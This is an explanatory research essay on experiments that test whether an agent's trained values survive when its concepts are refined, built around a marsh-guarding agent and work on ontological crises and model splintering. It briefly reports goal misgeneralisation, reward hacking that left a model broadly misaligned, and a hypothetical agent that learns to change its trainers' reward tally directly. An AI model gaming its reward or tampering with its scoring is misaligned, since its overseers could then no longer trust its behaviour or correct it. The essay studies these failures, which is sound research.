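# Experiments that refine a trained agent's concepts to test whether its values survive

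## Whether better concepts strengthen or weaken a learned value

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that operates software. As developers train an agent in stages, it acquires values, which are stable tendencies to choose some outcomes over others. It often acquires them while its understanding of the world is still crude. A small body of experiments tests what happens when that understanding improves. The experimenter gives an agent a value, lets it make distinctions it could not make before, and checks whether the value still guides its choices and is still directed at the right thing.

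Suppose an agent guards a marsh using a blurry sensor that shows every bird as a dark smudge on the water. Hunters have floated wooden decoys among the birds, and the decoys show up as the same smudge. The trainers want the agent to protect birds, so they reward it for each night on which foxes take none, and it learns to keep foxes away from smudges. After training, an engineer fits a sharper sensor, through which live birds and decoys look different. The agent might now guard only the birds, keep guarding both, or guard neither, since neither looks like what it learned to guard. Researchers disagree about which to expect because they disagree about what exactly the agent learned with the blurry sensor.

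### How an agent comes to have a world model and a value

A world model is whatever inside an agent represents how the world is and how it will change. Engineers build some agents with a component that predicts the next observation, while other agents learn a world model without being designed to. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide range of goals several steps away, with a bounded rate of failure, must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an algorithm can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. The longer the sequences of steps an agent can manage, the more accurate its model has to be. The theorem guarantees almost nothing about an agent that only handles goals one step ahead, so a marsh agent that merely chases the nearest fox may have very few concepts to improve.

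In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The agent's world model and its values can therefore develop together from the same reward. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports a small case, an agent trained with a common algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization in the survival game Crafter. The agent's "value function" is an estimate of the reward still to come and has little to do with values in the ordinary sense. The researchers changed one thing at a time in the game and recorded how the estimate moved. After long training, the estimate reflected how the game works. It also relied heavily on the agent's inventory of tools and materials to gauge how far an episode had progressed. The inventory is a proxy, a feature that goes together with the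 real target in training. These tests do not show whether the agent would keep collecting wood in a game where wood had no use.

Language models usually learn in the opposite order to the marsh agent. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and acquires most of its world model. Developers then train its values with examples of good answers, rewards from human or automated raters, or written principles. Many developers treat the pretrained model as a neutral base to which later training adds values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) disputes this and points to evidence of "alignment elasticity", a tendency of language models to resist further training and drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

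A refinement is any change after value training that lets the agent draw distinctions it could not draw before. Examples include the sharper sensor, a move to a larger world with new kinds of things in it, and further training of a language model on a subject it knew poorly. A concept split occurs when a refinement divides one of the agent's old categories into two or more, as when "smudge" divides into "bird" and "decoy".

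There is a formal argument for refining an agent's concepts. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an agent that ranks coarse options and is uncertain how each option's value is divided among its parts. Under the paper's conditions, splitting an option has strictly positive expected value, because the agent can choose the better part instead of accepting the average. In the marsh, suppose that eight in ten smudges are live birds and the agent has time to guard five. It protects four birds on average with the blurry sensor and can protect five with the sharp one. But the theorem assumes that the agent's rating of a smudge was an average over finer things it already valued to different degrees. The robust and brittle hypotheses disagree about whether value training produces such ratings.

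### The robust hypothesis

Under the robust hypothesis, the value attaches to a concept that tracks something real, and a better world model tracks the same thing more accurately. The marsh agent learned "bird" through a poor sensor and wasted effort on decoys because it misjudged which smudges were birds. A sharper sensor removes those errors.

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes a mechanism, suited to language models, by which value training could reuse concepts learned from prediction. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but finding "tree" inside it would take a lot of extra work. By contrast, in neural networks trained only to predict, researchers can often find a single neuron, or a direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction,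 a summary that keeps whatever is relevant far away from the tree and drops the rest, such as the position of each cell. Any predictor with limited capacity gains from such summaries, so different predictors should arrive at similar ones. If value training comes after prediction, the easiest way for the learner to satisfy its trainers may be to reuse a concept it already has. A marsh agent that had first watched thousands of hours of nature film would connect its reward to "bird" instead of building "smudge" from scratch.

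Wentworth thought this unlikely to work overall. He estimated a 70% chance that a broad class of predictors ends up with a simple internal representation of human values, a 10–20% chance that value training then makes use of it, and roughly a 10% chance that the whole path works in the short term. The main problem is that the training signal is always a proxy for what the trainers care about. The data must be good enough to pick out the intended concept, but noisy enough that the learner does not score even better by modelling how the data was produced. Wentworth grants that there may be no data that meets both conditions.

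Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), is more optimistic, for different reasons. He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are often small additions to a much larger network, and they work. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. People also discuss their values constantly, so a model that learns to predict text picks up those values along with the rest of its world model. Millidge admits that he does not fully understand how training instils a value in an agent that partly plans and partly acts from habit. This is a large gap for the marsh agent, which could represent "bird" perfectly well and still act on "smudge".

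The robust hypothesis also leans on the idea that better models converge on the same concepts, and researchers have tried to measure that. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as neural networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even between networks that learn from images and networks that learn from text, because all of them approach one statistical model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone inflates the usual similarity scores, in two ways:

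- Width. Where a network uses d internal dimensions and the researcher compares n test items, scores that compare whole representations have a chance level that grows roughly as d/n. Two wide networks with nothing in common can look alike.
- Depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. The best of many chance matches rises with the number of tries, and deeper networks offer more tries.

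Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling which item in one network corresponds to which item in the other, and counting only the similarity that exceeds what shuffling produces. After the correction, the convergence in whole-representation scores largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. The neighbour score measures what share of the k items nearest to a given item are the same in two networks, and its chance level is only k/(n−1), or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. So the networks agreed on which items are close together, but not on how far apart items are. This is some support for the robust hypothesis, but a value needs a boundary between what it covers and what it does not, and agreement about neighbours does not determine where that boundary falls.

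The finding is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for picking the best layer can remove the signal of global convergence, which leaves the question open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more basic objection: similar representations show that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, which is a much weaker claim than that they converge on reality. For example, every agent that learned through the blurry sensor would share the concept "smudge", though the smudge comes from the sensor.

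### The brittle hypothesis

On the brittle hypothesis, value training attaches the value to features that happened to occur together, such as being dark, low in the water, and about the size of a duck. No single concept of "bird" unites them. Once finer perception lets the agent represent these features separately, nothing in its training determines which of them the value should follow.

An agent's goal misgeneralises when the agent performs capably in training and remains capable under new conditions, but pursues a different goal there from the one its trainers rewarded. For example, a game agent described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) was rewarded for getting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may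 cause this failure. The blurry marsh is such an environment, because "guard birds" and "guard smudges" led to the same behaviour every night.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written in 2026 at Goodfire AI, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, explains why further learning might not repair the mistake. Suppose a model has picked up a false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. Using the rule produces failing code and contradictory calculations, and a capable model can trace the error. If a model trained to be nice has also picked up a tendency to make people dependent on it, that tendency causes no such failures, and if the model examines the tendency at all, it judges it by the values it already has. Similarly, a marsh agent that mistakes a decoy for a bird will find out because the decoy never flies,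 but an agent that values decoys has made no factual error that experience in the marsh could correct.

If the agent valued whatever its trainers had in mind, every new fact about birds would help it pursue that value. The Goodfire essay accepts this but argues that the trainers would first have to instil that value cleanly enough for it to dominate the agent's other values. This seems right, and it returns the dispute to the training signal, which Wentworth also identified as the weak point.

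The severity of the problem probably depends on the size of the refinement. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong contrasted a car painted a slightly different colour, where there is one trivial way to extend the concept, with extreme changes of ontology (the set of things a world model contains), where it is unclear what to do. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011) describes the extreme case, in which nothing in the new world model matches the old category. A decoy is a fairly easy case for a person, who knows why anyone would guard a marsh, but the agent has only its training to go on.

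### A simpler value in place of the old ones

An agent might also reinterpret its old values as cases of something simpler and broader. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named this process in his 2023 essay *Value systematization*. Scientists do the same with beliefs, as when Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Ngo's main human example is utilitarianism, which starts from ordinary moral intuitions, ends with concern for welfare, and overrides several of those intuitions. How far the process goes depends on the pressure towards simplicity and the pressure to preserve existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism. He suggests that the usual way of training neural networks creates some of both pressures, because it changes a network in small steps and also favours simple solutions.

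Ngo measures the simplicity of a value against the concepts that the agent already uses to predict the world, so new concepts can change which value is simplest. With a sharp sensor, the marsh agent may come to distinguish frogs, eggs and foxes, and "protect living things" may then summarise its old choices more compactly than "protect birds". The most compact summary may instead be "keep the trainers' tally from falling", which would look like bird protection until the agent found a way to change the tally directly. Ngo also describes the reverse process, value concretization. An agent with a broad value for wildlife may end up valuing only birds after further training in a marsh where birds are the only wildlife.

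Ngo concedes that all this is very speculative, and commenters on his essay argue at length about whether it would happen. One commenter imagines someone who wants a certain gear to turn once a minute, has a correct model of that gear, and then learns what it does in the larger machine. The commenter sees no reason for the wish to change, because an agent translates its values into broader terms for convenience and keeps the originals underneath. Ngo replies that hardly any model of a valued thing is complete. When the gear wears down, it becomes unclear whether a repaired gear is the same one. The person may also find that what mattered was driving the piston, whichever gear does it. The commenter attributes the uncertainty about the repaired gear to an ontological crisis, and the shift to the piston to learning what one had valued all along.

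Neither persuaded the other, but their exchange distinguishes two kinds of new knowledge that an experiment could vary independently. The sharper sensor corrects the agent's model of what it values, while a lesson on how the marsh drains only adds context. If the commenter is right, only the correction should disturb the value.

### What an experiment could add

Both sides accept that a better world model will contain a better concept of "bird". They disagree about what value training attached the value to, which depends on the particular agent, its data and the concepts it had at the time. Those earlier concepts can matter a great deal. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two language models with identical value training could adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on just beforehand, in a stage called midtraining.

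Comparisons with people do not help much, because each side can find examples that support it. Physics students learn that solid objects are excitations of quantum fields and still like the same music. But a believer who loses faith in God may have to rebuild most of what gave their life direction.

Observing ordinary AI development does not settle the question either, because a model's concepts are refined alongside other changes. A language model that learns more chemistry also becomes more capable in general and goes through many further adjustments, which can overwrite earlier learning whether or not any concept has changed. If its values weaken, any of these changes could be the cause.

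An experimenter who builds the marsh can separate these causes because she knows which smudges were birds, controls when the sensor sharpens, and can give a second copy of the agent the same extra training with the old sensor. Most existing studies run only part of this design, but the predictions are clear enough to test. If the robust hypothesis holds, the agent with the sharp sensor should protect more live birds than its copy and spend less effort on decoys, without any new reward for telling them apart. If the brittle one holds, its choices should follow whichever feature the value happened to attach to, and should shift when the experimenter changes which features occur together in training. Systematization could go unnoticed in a test with only birds and decoys, so the experimenter also has to include a frog threatened by the fox or give the agent access to the tally.

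## What counts as keeping a value when a concept splits

Suppose the engineer fits the sharp sensor and the marsh agent goes on guarding birds and decoys alike. It guarded every smudge before and still guards the same objects, so in one sense it has kept its value. But the trainers wanted it to protect birds, and it now spends time on decoys that it can see are wooden. Before the sensor changes, the experimenter has to decide whether keeping a value means guarding the same objects or doing what the trainers intended. Otherwise she can describe almost any outcome as the one she expected.

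### Translating a utility function

Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, treats the problem as one of translation. He writes the agent's goal as a utility function U, which gives every state in the old ontology a number, higher for better states. When the agent adopts a new ontology, U has no numbers for the new states. De Blanc therefore looks for a map φ (phi) from the new ontology to the old. For each new state s, φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each old state o. The translated utility, written U∘φ, is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

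(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o), summed over all old states o.

If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the agent values the new state at 7.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc works with simple models that consist of hidden states, the probability that each action moves the agent from one state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He wants φ to depend only on this structure, not on the states' names. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match each state to its counterpart, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should nearly do so. He thinks this is reasonable because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

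To find such a map, he also builds a second one that runs from the old ontology to the new. He judges the pair by how well each model can stand in for the other:

- Movement. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly, for every action.
- Sensing. Translate a new state into the old model and predict the sensor reading there. The prediction should match the new model's own.

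The same tests apply in the opposite direction, from old to new and back. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He chooses the two maps that minimize the total mismatch.

jimrandomh (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, opened a discussion of the method on the forum LessWrong. One reader there thought it premature to look for an algorithm when the choice of ontology raises so many unsolved philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had picked Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

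### Four positions that turn out to be five

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor reads left end, right end, or neither. The agent wants to stand at the right end, but then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc thinks it should obviously still go to the right end, though one might make a weak argument for stopping a step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent believed.

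De Blanc's program started from random maps, made small changes and kept the ones that helped. Different runs gave different maps, and he reports the best of ten. That map sends both ends to the old ends, and the positions next to them to their old counterparts. It sends the middle position to the old second position with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. De Blanc translated only the right-end goal, but the same map can be used to translate other goals with simple arithmetic.

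| New position | Old position it corresponds to | Goal: right end | Goal: old position 2 | Goal: further right is better (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.50 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The right-end goal survives intact, but the corridor makes this easy because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models and the refinement does not split it. The extra position is one of the inner positions, which all give the same sensor reading. An agent that wanted to stand in the old second position ends up with a blurred goal that assigns the middle position half the full value. An agent that preferred to be further right does well, because averaging gives the middle position a value between those of its neighbours.

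De Blanc remarks that translating a state to the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end positions, but the map does worst on the new middle position, which has no counterpart in the old model. The middle position comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as each of its neighbours.

The method doesn't cover the sharp sensor in the marsh, because de Blanc assumes that the sensor readings stay the same and leaves new sensors for later work. It could apply to an agent that kept the blurry sensor and worked out, from the smudges that never fly, that there were two kinds of object. If the agent's old model contained only smudges and open water, φ would map both "bird" and "decoy" to "smudge", and U∘φ would give each the full value of a smudge. This kind of translation never makes an agent prefer one part of an old category to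 another when both parts map wholly onto it. The result might change if the old model also had a category for driftwood, which never flies either. De Blanc's criterion compares how things behave, so it could map decoys partly to driftwood and lower their value.

### Armstrong's objection from carbon-13

Stuart Armstrong argues that in the simplest cases there is no correct translation. Suppose developers train an agent to make diamonds, and the only carbon it encounters is carbon-12, the common form. They reward carbon-12 arranged as diamond, but not carbon-12 in other arrangements or any other element. The agent then gains access to carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron. It could treat carbon-13 as carbon or as another worthless element, and both policies fit all its training examples.

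A method that picks one of the two must therefore add an assumption from elsewhere. De Blanc assumes that things that behave alike have similar value. His criterion would presumably accept carbon-13, which forms the same bonds as carbon-12, but a collector who cared about purity would reject it, and the training data doesn't show that the collector is wrong.

Armstrong thinks the answer has to come from a richer set of values. If the agent is making diamonds for some larger purpose, such as a wedding ring, it can check whether carbon-13 serves that purpose. If it also cares about beauty, it has some reason to accept carbon-13, and if it cares about precision, it has some reason to refuse. The agent or its designer may also have preferences about how its preferences should extend to new cases. A toy model with a single bare goal leaves out all of these. Armstrong concludes that such models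 mislead people into looking for a formula, when the difficulty is for the designers to work out what they want.

He is right that we cannot decide about carbon-13 from a formula alone, but an experimenter can add a second goal to a toy world. If she also rewarded the marsh agent for chicks hatched in spring, it would have a reason to drop the decoys, which lay no eggs. She could then compare it with an agent that has only the first goal.

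### When a reward carries over and when it splinters

Armstrong calls this problem model splintering. It happens when features that used to occur together no longer do, so that an old concept no longer clearly applies. He does not claim that every refinement leaves a value undetermined. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain all occurred together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and bring the patient back. A police system that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing their patients' deaths.

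Armstrong defines the splintering of a reward by comparing a coarse model with a refined one. The refined model covers everything the coarse one covers, and several refined situations may correspond to one coarse situation. A "refactoring" of the old reward is a reward on the refined model that gives each of these situations the same reward as its coarse counterpart. The refined model may also contain situations with no coarse counterpart, and refactorings can differ on those. The reward splinters if its natural refactorings disagree, and otherwise it carries over.

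Suppose an agent is rewarded for guarding the birds in a marsh where all the birds are dark and paddle, and nothing else is dark or paddles. A sharper sensor then lets the agent register colour and movement separately. "Guard dark things" and "guard things that paddle" are now different rewards, but they pick out the same objects, so the old reward has carried over. The finer features cause a problem only when something has one without the other, as when a white swan lands and only the second reward covers it. Armstrong makes this point with a factory that sorts red cubes from blue eggs.

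Only natural refactorings count, because otherwise almost every reward would splinter whenever anything new appeared. For example, "Guard dark things, except any that arrive on a Tuesday in May" also fits the training if no bird arrived on such a day. Armstrong requires natural refactorings to be simple, but how simple they must be and how much disagreement to tolerate remain matters of judgement, so splintering comes in degrees.

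Under this definition, checking each refinement only against the previous step can miss an ambiguity in the agent's original training. Suppose an agent that sees only colour learns to guard dark things in a training marsh, then moves to a larger one where some paddling birds are white and some buoys are black. It keeps guarding dark things. When it later gains the ability to see movement, "guard dark things" carries over again, because the agent has been applying that rule in the larger marsh. Each step looks safe, but the original training fitted "guard things that paddle" equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends that an agent check its newest model against its training environment instead of its previous model.

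### Answers to the objection

An experiment can show what a diamond-maker does with carbon-13, but Armstrong's argument is about what it ought to do. When the training data don't settle the choice, it depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions to others. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier that learns to tell wolves from foxes when every wolf stands on snow and every fox on grass. It may learn to tell white from green instead. Similarly, a medical system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs was detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. An experimenter can train many diamond-makers in the same way, offer each of them carbon-13, and count how many use it. She would learn something about the learning algorithm, but she would need a further standard to call either choice a loss of the value.

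The designer of a toy world can supply that standard by deciding in advance that carbon-13 counts, and because she made the world, her decision can't be a misreading of it. But the agent may have had no way to learn what she decided. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay about extracting answers from a model's internal concepts, argues that one can construct two settings that share every labelled example but have different correct answers for some new case. No learner can be sure of being right in both, so the only safe response to that case is to decline to answer. If the designer scores the diamond-maker on carbon-13 anyway, a wrong answer may show only that she never taught it the right one. She can avoid this by scoring only the cases that the training could have settled, or by giving credit for asking.

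Armstrong's carbon-13 example is unusually hard because the agent has never encountered carbon-13. But about one in a hundred carbon atoms in nature is carbon-13, so a diamond-maker trained on natural carbon would have earned the same reward for both kinds. When it learned to tell them apart, nothing in its training would give it a reason to treat them differently. If it then rejected every carbon-13 atom, it would be changing its behaviour on cases its training covered. It would still be unclear whether a diamond made entirely of carbon-13 should count, since the agent never saw one in training.

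*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, makes a similar distinction between two tasks. One is to restate "carbon" in terms of protons and neutrons, supposing that carbon had only one isotope. The other is to decide about edge cases such as carbon-14, which the article compares to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. When people describe a person by the parts of a mind, they can see that a chimpanzee has some of those parts and lacks others, but these biological facts don't determine how much that matters. A toy experiment can test whether an agent can restate a concept in new terms, even if it can't settle how much to care about chimpanzees.

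### An agent that never leaves its ontology

A more basic reply to both de Blanc and Armstrong is that an agent never has an ontological crisis if its designer writes its beliefs and utility function in the same ontology. The agent can only consider hypotheses stated in that ontology, so it can never discover that the ontology is wrong. Strange evidence will either confuse it or lead it to an explanation that uses the old categories, and its utility function will still apply unchanged. In de Blanc's corridor, by contrast, the agent explicitly moves from one model to another.

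Arbital describes an extreme example, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that considers only universes made of the atoms of classical physics. Its goal is to maximise the amount of diamond, which it measures by counting carbon atoms bound to four others. When it sees the results of quantum experiments in the real universe, the simplest explanation open to it is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, so it may never make a diamond that anyone wants, even though its value has survived perfectly.

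The same could happen in the marsh. An agent that can think only in smudges would take the sharp pictures as some odd effect of smudges, and would protect no more birds than before. So the absence of a crisis doesn't prove success, and the experimenter needs to check that a refinement has taken place at all. This can be hard to tell in a neural network, where learning usually changes the strength of connections without adding new parts. Researchers could disagree about whether such a network has acquired a new ontology, but they can agree more easily on whether it has learned to tell birds from decoys.

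A commenter on the Arbital article suspects that the whole problem comes from the toy example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it. If an agent learned what "diamond" refers to, the commenter expects its idea of diamond to adjust along with its beliefs about physics. This is close to the robust hypothesis. A trained agent is the right place to test it, since nobody writes the agent's value down in a fixed ontology.

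### Three standards

**The designer's intention.** The experimenter decides beforehand what the value is for and scores the agent against that. In the marsh example, she wants the agent to protect live birds. An agent that guards only live birds passes, one that guards both birds and decoys falls short, and one that abandons both fails. This standard matters most to anyone who wants to use the agent. De Blanc also relied on it when he judged his map by whether the result agreed with his intuitions about the corridor.

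Its weakness is that designers do not foresee everything. Before the first heart transplant, nobody had a firm view on whether the patient died during the operation. The marsh designer might likewise never have considered an injured bird that cannot recover, or a tame duck that a hunter uses as a decoy. She has to restrict the test to cases she had a view on in advance, and the injured birds and decoys qualify only because she wrote down the answers before the sensor changed.

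**The training history.** The experimenter describes the events of training in the finer concepts and asks which values fit them. In the marsh, the trainers rewarded the agent for each night on which foxes took no bird. The agent therefore lost the reward when a fox reached an unguarded bird, but not when a fox reached an unguarded decoy. If the experimenter has a record of which smudges were birds and which were decoys, she can see that the reward depended on the birds. But if the agent had time to guard every smudge every night, no such difference arose, and the history fits "guard birds" and "guard both" equally well.

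The agent itself may reach a different conclusion from the same history. Armstrong has suggested that an agent could review its past choices and ask which utility function, in its new ontology, would best explain them. The marsh agent treated birds and decoys alike, so its past choices support guarding both, even where its past rewards support guarding only birds. A commenter noted that explaining such choices properly requires a description of the agent's old, confused ontology, which brings back the original translation problem. The experimenter should therefore state whether she is judging by the rewards or the choices. By either standard, an agent that stops guarding birds has lost the value.

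**The agent's own translation.** By this standard, the agent keeps its value if it goes on valuing whatever its old concept picked out, as in U∘φ. This works only if the new ontology can still express the old concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a condition that guarantees this. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden concepts. In each agent's model, the observations are independent given the concept. Alice's concept is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever concept he uses, if and only if each observation alone determines hers.

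For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be determined from either of two distant portions of the gas, and nothing else connects those portions. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that Bob uses the first observation as his concept. Alice's concept must then be a function of the first observation. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of the second. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

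If Alice is the agent before refinement and Bob is the same agent afterwards, the theorem guarantees that the old concept survives, but not that the agent still cares about it. The guarantee covers only observations that both models predict alike, so it does not extend to the new readings of a sharper sensor. The marsh example doesn't need the theorem, however, because a smudge is anything that is a bird or a decoy. The sharp-eyed agent can therefore express its old value exactly, and it passes if it guards both birds and decoys.

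*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers a way to check the rest of the agent's values. It divides a utility function into local terms, one for each variable in a causal model, given that variable's direct effects. When someone intervenes to fix a variable, only the terms for its direct causes need revising. The paper covers changes to a causal model, not split concepts, but extending the idea to them suggests a sensible test. If the marsh agent also values a charged battery, splitting "smudge" should not change that value. The agent may use less power once it stops guarding wood, but it should not start letting the battery run flat.

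Under this third standard, an agent that keeps guarding the birds but stops guarding the decoys has changed its value, even though its trainers wanted the change. The only exception is an agent whose old rating of a smudge was already an estimate of something finer, such as the chance that a live bird was there. That agent keeps its value when it stops guarding the decoys. The experimenter cannot tell the two agents apart by their choices in the blurry marsh, so she cannot apply the standard until she knows what the agent valued before the split.

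## The stages of the experiment and its control groups

In the full design, the marsh agent goes through six stages. The experimenter gives it a coarse world model, trains it to protect birds, and checks that it does. She then sharpens its concepts without any further signal about what to protect, checks that it can now tell birds from decoys, and makes it choose between them. Control copies of the agent go through the same training with one piece missing or the pieces in a different order.

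### From the blurry sensor to the test

The coarse world model must not let the agent tell birds from decoys when value training begins. Otherwise, a sharper sensor later on refines nothing relevant to the test. The experimenter can check for this by training a separate program to sort birds from decoys using only the blurry readings. If the program does better than guessing, perhaps because readings over a few nights show that decoys never fly, the agent could learn the difference too. Language models are harder to test this way because pretraining covers most subjects. The experimenter has to find a subject that the model knows poorly, or invent one.

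During value training, the experimenter records which smudges were birds, gives the agent too little time to guard every smudge, and writes down the standard she will use to judge the agent.

Next she switches off the reward, puts the agent in a marsh it has not seen, and checks that it protects what it was trained to protect. Without this check she might report the loss of a value that the agent never had. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, ran such a check on a language model. They trained it on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked compassion for animals with good outcomes, then asked it 26 questions about animal welfare. It scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content.

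Passing the check doesn't show how firmly the agent holds the value. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, added documents to a model's midtraining that described reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking. They hoped this belief would keep the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later learned to hack rewards, but it did so anyway. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found something similar for a skill. Their small language models predicted text about music almost equally well after training on it, but those that had also trained on it during pretraining lost less of this ability when all the models later trained on chemistry. So groups trained separately until their scores match may still differ in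 how durable their values are. It is safer to train one agent and copy it, so that all the groups that share its value training start from identical networks.

### Why the reward has to stop

Suppose the trainers leave the reward on after they fit the sharp sensor. For the first few nights the agent divides its time between birds and decoys, foxes take some of the unguarded birds, and the reward drops. After some weeks the agent guards only birds. This doesn't show that its value survived refinement, because the reward would have taught the same behavior to an agent that lost all interest in birds on the first night.

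Much of the research on agents with changed senses leaves some such signal on, because engineers want the agent to perform well again as soon as possible. *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization* (2022) describes an agent that gets better sensors and reuses its earlier model of the world while it relearns the task. *Reward as Observation* (2026) trains a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, to work from the reward instead of from the sensors. In a world where everything looks different, this policy teaches an agent that uses the new observations. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues (2024) moved an agent from a flat world into a three-dimensional one and compared how long it took to relearn with how long a copy with scrambled knowledge took. These are reasonable ways to measure how much old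 learning helps with new learning, but they can't show what the agent would have done without further teaching.

The signal can also enter in less obvious ways. Replay, which many researchers use to reduce forgetting, mixes earlier training data into later training, and if that data includes the value training, the agent is still being trained on the reward. A world model that learns to predict the reward along with the next observation also receives the signal. A language model could receive it from a textbook on wetlands that explains how to tell a decoy from a duck and mentions that only the duck is worth protecting. The experimenter would have to remove such remarks, and some of them will be hard to spot.

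Refinement without reward is practical. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to earn reward from camera images and, at the same time, to solve a second task that needs no reward. In the movement environments, the second task was to work out from two successive images which action the agent had taken between them. The researchers then changed the surroundings, switched off the reward, and let the agents go on learning from the second task alone. This improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments. The changes were to features such as colours, textures, lighting and backgrounds, so the agents were learning to recognise familiar things that looked different, and none of their categories split into finer ones.

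### What the agent learned, and what it does with it

After the refinement, the experimenter checks that the agents with the sharp sensor can tell birds from decoys. She might have each agent's world model predict which objects will take off when a fox comes near. The agents with the sharp sensor should predict this accurately, and those still using the blurry one should do no better than before.

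Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) included a check of this kind in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained a language model to predict what would happen next in simulated households, then had a second model judge its predictions on 1,200 steps not used in its training. They scored its success at household tasks separately, which proved necessary because prediction accuracy and task success often moved in different directions.

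For the final test, the experimenter places a live bird and a decoy so far apart that the agent can guard only one of them, and lets a fox in. She gives no reward and switches off learning, since an agent that can still learn may change its behaviour during the test. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers a good template. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects, many of them new to the agent. For each pair they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, and how often it reached neither. The marsh test also needs a count of "neither", because an agent that abandons birds and decoys alike would otherwise look undecided. The agents' choices in the mazes were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted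 which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs Brown and Young had held back.

The experimenter also needs trials that make sense to the agent both before and after the refinement. An agent with blurry vision can only guess between a bird and a decoy, but it can choose between a threatened bird and a battery-charging post. The bird-and-post trials show whether the agent still cares about birds at all, and the bird-and-decoy trials show how reliably it picks the bird over the decoy.

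### Loss that has nothing to do with concepts

If the agent protects fewer birds after the sensor changes, forgetting is the first thing to rule out. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, the advantage in compassion disappeared after 5,000 samples of ordinary training unrelated to animals. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a case in which harmless further training erased the behaviour that the researchers had installed but left the model's abilities intact. Neither case was an attempt to refine a concept, but an experimenter who compared only before and after could easily have blamed the new knowledge for the loss.

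The matched control gets the same amount and kind of further training as the refined agent, but without the refinement. In the marsh, it is a copy of the value-trained agent that keeps the blurry sensor.

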